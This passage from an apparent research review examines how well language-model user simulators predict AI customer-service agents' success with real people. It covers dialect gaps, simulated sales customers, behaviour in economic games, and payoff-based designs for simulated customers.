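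The causes of failure differed more than the averages. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone was at fault in 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but in only 24 per cent of those with people. The customer alone was at fault in 40 per cent of the failures with simulated customers and 62 per cent of those with people. People misunderstood the task, were ambiguous or did only part of what the instructions asked. The agent omitted or misstated required information in 31 per cent of simulated conversations and in 12 to 24 per cent of those with people, depending on the group.

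A developer who tested only with simulated customers would probably work on the agent's reporting and neglect misunderstandings. But some failures caused by customers' mistakes also count as the agent's, because a better agent could prevent them, for example by repeating the order back before changing it.

### Where the two studies disagree

| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
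| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| Tasks tested with people | 165, retail and airline | 18, retail only |
| Success with people in the United States | 63.6% | 45.2% |
| Success with simulated customers | Up to 77.8% | 50.0% by design |
| Reported error | Mostly too high | Too low on the hardest tasks, too high on moderate ones |

Both studies found that simulated customers overstate success on average. They differ on the hardest tasks, where GPT-4o never succeeded with simulated customers but did so 30.8 per cent of the time with people.

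The way Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks may explain much of this. If the simulated success rate is zero, the human rate can only be equal or higher. An agent that would succeed on a task 31 per cent of the time in the long run still has a 16 per cent chance (0.69⁵) of failing all five runs. Running the hardest tasks again with the same simulator would probably have produced some successes too. When the researchers told the simulator to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level, probably partly by chance.

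The same explanation doesn't work for the tasks with a simulated rate of 60 per cent, where the rate with people was 39.0 per cent. Retail tasks averaged 68 per cent overall with this simulator, so tasks chosen because they scored 60 per cent should, if anything, have scored higher on a second try. The simulator therefore seems to have inflated the rate for these tasks, though there were only three of them.

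The human success rate in the larger study may be too high. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to remove conversations in which participants had played their role badly or answered the survey carelessly. This filtering probably excluded some of the misunderstandings that caused so many failures in the other study. If so, simulated customers inflate the success rate by more than the published figures show.

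### Worse predictions for some dialects

Within the United States, Seshadri and colleagues compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6 per cent of conversations with the first group and 39.4 per cent with the second, a significant difference after adjusting for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1 and 33.4 per cent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people.

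The researchers measured the simulator's accuracy for each group by averaging the gap between simulated and human success across the six difficulty levels:

calibration error = Σ wᵢ · |human successᵢ − simulated successᵢ|

where wᵢ is the share of human conversations at level i. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, it was 18.9 for Indian participants, 17.6 for Nigerians and 15.6 for Kenyans. These groups had about 40 people who each did four tasks, so even a perfect simulator would have shown an error of about 5 points by chance, and the differences between the three countries mean little.

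The two American groups wrote messages of similar length and used polite expressions about equally often. Something these counts don't measure must therefore cause the disparity, so a developer couldn't remove it just by making the simulator's messages as long and as polite as people's.

### What better prompts achieve

Telling a simulator to behave more like a person has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 per cent, closer to the 11 per cent found in people's messages. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for people, and emotional language became rarer. The overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

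In the other study, giving the simulated customer an Indian name and home city reduced the calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. The equivalent prompt for Kenya increased the error by 8.6 points.

Chen studied 2,790 real conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model read the exchange so far and wrote the customer's next message. A second model rated the real and simulated messages on a five-step scale from resisting to deciding to buy. On average, the simulated messages were rated 0.09 steps closer to buying than the real ones for customers who later bought, and 0.40 steps closer for those who didn't. Among the non-buyers, 25 per cent of real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5 per cent of simulated ones.

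Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient cut its average bias to a fifth of its original size, but barely reduced the difference between buyers and non-buyers. Chen concludes that the simulator can act uninterested, but not when simulating the right people.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show a difference if it lacked access to the customer's private motives. Suppose that at some point in a conversation, half of real customers resist and half stay interested, and that mostly the interested ones go on to buy. A simulator that resists half of the time matches the average, but it will seem too interested compared with the non-buyers and not interested enough compared with the buyers. The experiment is better evidence that simulated customers are too interested on average. It also suggests giving each simulated customer a motive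 before the conversation starts, since the transcript doesn't reveal it.

### Strategic variety

Games make it easier to see whether a group of simulated people varies as real people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from 2024. In a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess, each model's guesses bunched at one or two numbers. The largest model answered 44.44 almost every time. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, spread the guesses more widely around one number but did not produce the mixture of reasoning levels found in people.

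Teo's measure of relative spread was 0.109 for a single configuration, 0.179 for a pool of different configurations and 0.200 for people. Pooling closes most of the gap with people, but the variety it adds is not always meaningful. For example, one heavily compressed model guessed about 0.9 on average, which looks like near-perfect reasoning, but the uncompressed version guessed 39.

The models also did not reproduce how people's behaviour changes over repeated play. In a ten-round public goods game, people's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. Yet when Teo told the largest model what others had given, it matched them about as closely as human conditional cooperators do. These are small, old models from one family, so the result may not hold for current ones. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found that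 people and language models also differ in repeated rock-paper-scissors.

#### The missing free riders

In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) ran 540 agents built from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four drew materials from what the instructions described as a shared, regenerating store. After eight periods, each agent stated how much it would take for each possible average amount taken by the others. None chose to take the maximum regardless of what the others took. By contrast, about 30 per cent of people in the study by Fischbacher and colleagues were free riders.

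This is weaker evidence than it looks. The store posed no real dilemma, because every agent received whatever it asked for and nothing it took affected anyone else. The human figure also comes from a different game. Within each condition, all the agents had the same prompt, so the researchers never tested whether varied descriptions would produce free riders.

One condition did give the agents a reason to take more. Each started with a reserve of 50 units and lost 20 in each of the eight periods, so it had to take at least (160 − 50)/8 = 13.75 a period on average to survive. Between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents, depending on the model, ran out. They seem to have followed the story about conserving a shared store even when that meant running out themselves. But language models do not always cooperate too much. Downes and colleagues cite another study in which reasoning models became free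 riders in public goods games.

#### A model that matches human averages

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues report a more encouraging result in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025). They gave three small open models the 121 games that Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues had tested at the Barcelona festival. They ran each game 20 times, without giving the models descriptions of different people.

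| Player | Average cooperation | Correlation with people | Correlation with Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48% | 1 by definition | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Llama tracked people's cooperation from game to game better than equilibrium predictions did, but its cooperation rate was still typically off by about 18 percentage points, some of which is chance. When the researchers asked for a one-word answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. To get the match above, they repeatedly revised the instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to filter out illogical answers. These steps may have removed some of the mistakes that a test partner should make.

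The result concerns average cooperation, not types of people, so it is consistent with the finding that free riders were missing. The 20 runs of a game were separate calls to one model, not 20 individuals with habits that lasted from game to game. Mistral's choices resembled those of the optimists in the Barcelona study, who aim for the highest possible payoff, and Qwen's were close to equilibrium. A mixture of models might therefore cover more types than any one of them, but choosing its proportions would require human data.

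### Fixing each user's depth, noise and motives

Behavioural models could supply some of this variety if developers gave each simulated user a fixed type. Evidence from single choices supports this. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe an early experiment in which GPT-3 always chose the highest total payoff by default but followed a different motive when assigned one. The agents' choices matched people's when 52 per cent of the agents were selfish, 32 per cent maximised the total payoff and 15 per cent cared about fairness. Manning and Horton's level-based instructions and Jackson and colleagues' trait-based types worked similarly.

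Prompts may not keep a simulated user consistent through a long conversation. Downes and colleagues cite work in which language models trained on explicit economic preferences behaved more coherently than models without that training, while prompting alone did not teach them the underlying decision rule.

Another option is to have a small program decide whether the customer accepts an offer, objects or leaves, and to use the language model only to put the decision into words. Suppose a customer wants a $30 refund, gives it a 50 per cent chance and expects to write five more messages, each taking $2 worth of effort. Staying is worth 0.5 × 30 − 5 × 2 = $5, and leaving is worth $0. With a precision of 0.5, the logit formula gives a 92 per cent chance of staying. If two useless replies lower the customer's estimate to 20 per cent, and the customer still expects to write five more messages, staying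 is worth −$4 and the chance of staying falls to 12 per cent. A less patient customer, for whom each message takes $4 worth of effort, would probably leave at the start.

These numbers are invented, but they show how a few settings can create customers who leave for a reason. Reasoning depth could vary too. A level-0 customer would only state the request, while a level-1 customer would think about what the agent needs and include the order number.

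A developer would have to estimate the settings from real users, since tau-bench's instructions rank a customer's preferences but don't quantify how much the customer minds effort or delay. The simulated population would then need two checks, which *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) calls population-level and trace-level fidelity. The first compares overall patterns with those of real users, and the second checks that each simulated user keeps the same goals, constraints and persona throughout a conversation.

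#### What payoffs leave out

A payoff-based model selects from a predefined list of options. It can determine that a customer objects, but not how they word the objection, which could be a polite paragraph or "wrong reservation" typed twice. It also doesn't specify which details a customer forgets, how they misread a question or what dialect they write in. These omissions matter because misunderstandings and incomplete answers caused many of the agent's failures with people in *Lost in Simulation*, and the agent did much worse with speakers of one dialect. Adding noise to the simulated customer's decisions would not reproduce either problem.

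Developers can script some conversational difficulties directly. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) added four kinds of uncooperative behaviour to simulated users, including those in tau-bench, without changing the users' goals. Leading agents performed markedly worse. Like the hand-written tests in Overcooked, these scripts need no model of reasoning, but they don't show how often real customers behave this way.

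None of these studies built simulated users from fitted levels, noise and motives and then checked whether the failures they exposed also occur with real users. Chen's sales conversations would suit a first trial. A developer could fit a distribution of motives to half of the customers, simulate the other half without using their outcomes, and compare how many simulated and real customers resist, lose interest or buy. A match would support the model of customers' decisions, but the developer would still have to test with people whether the agent understands what they write.
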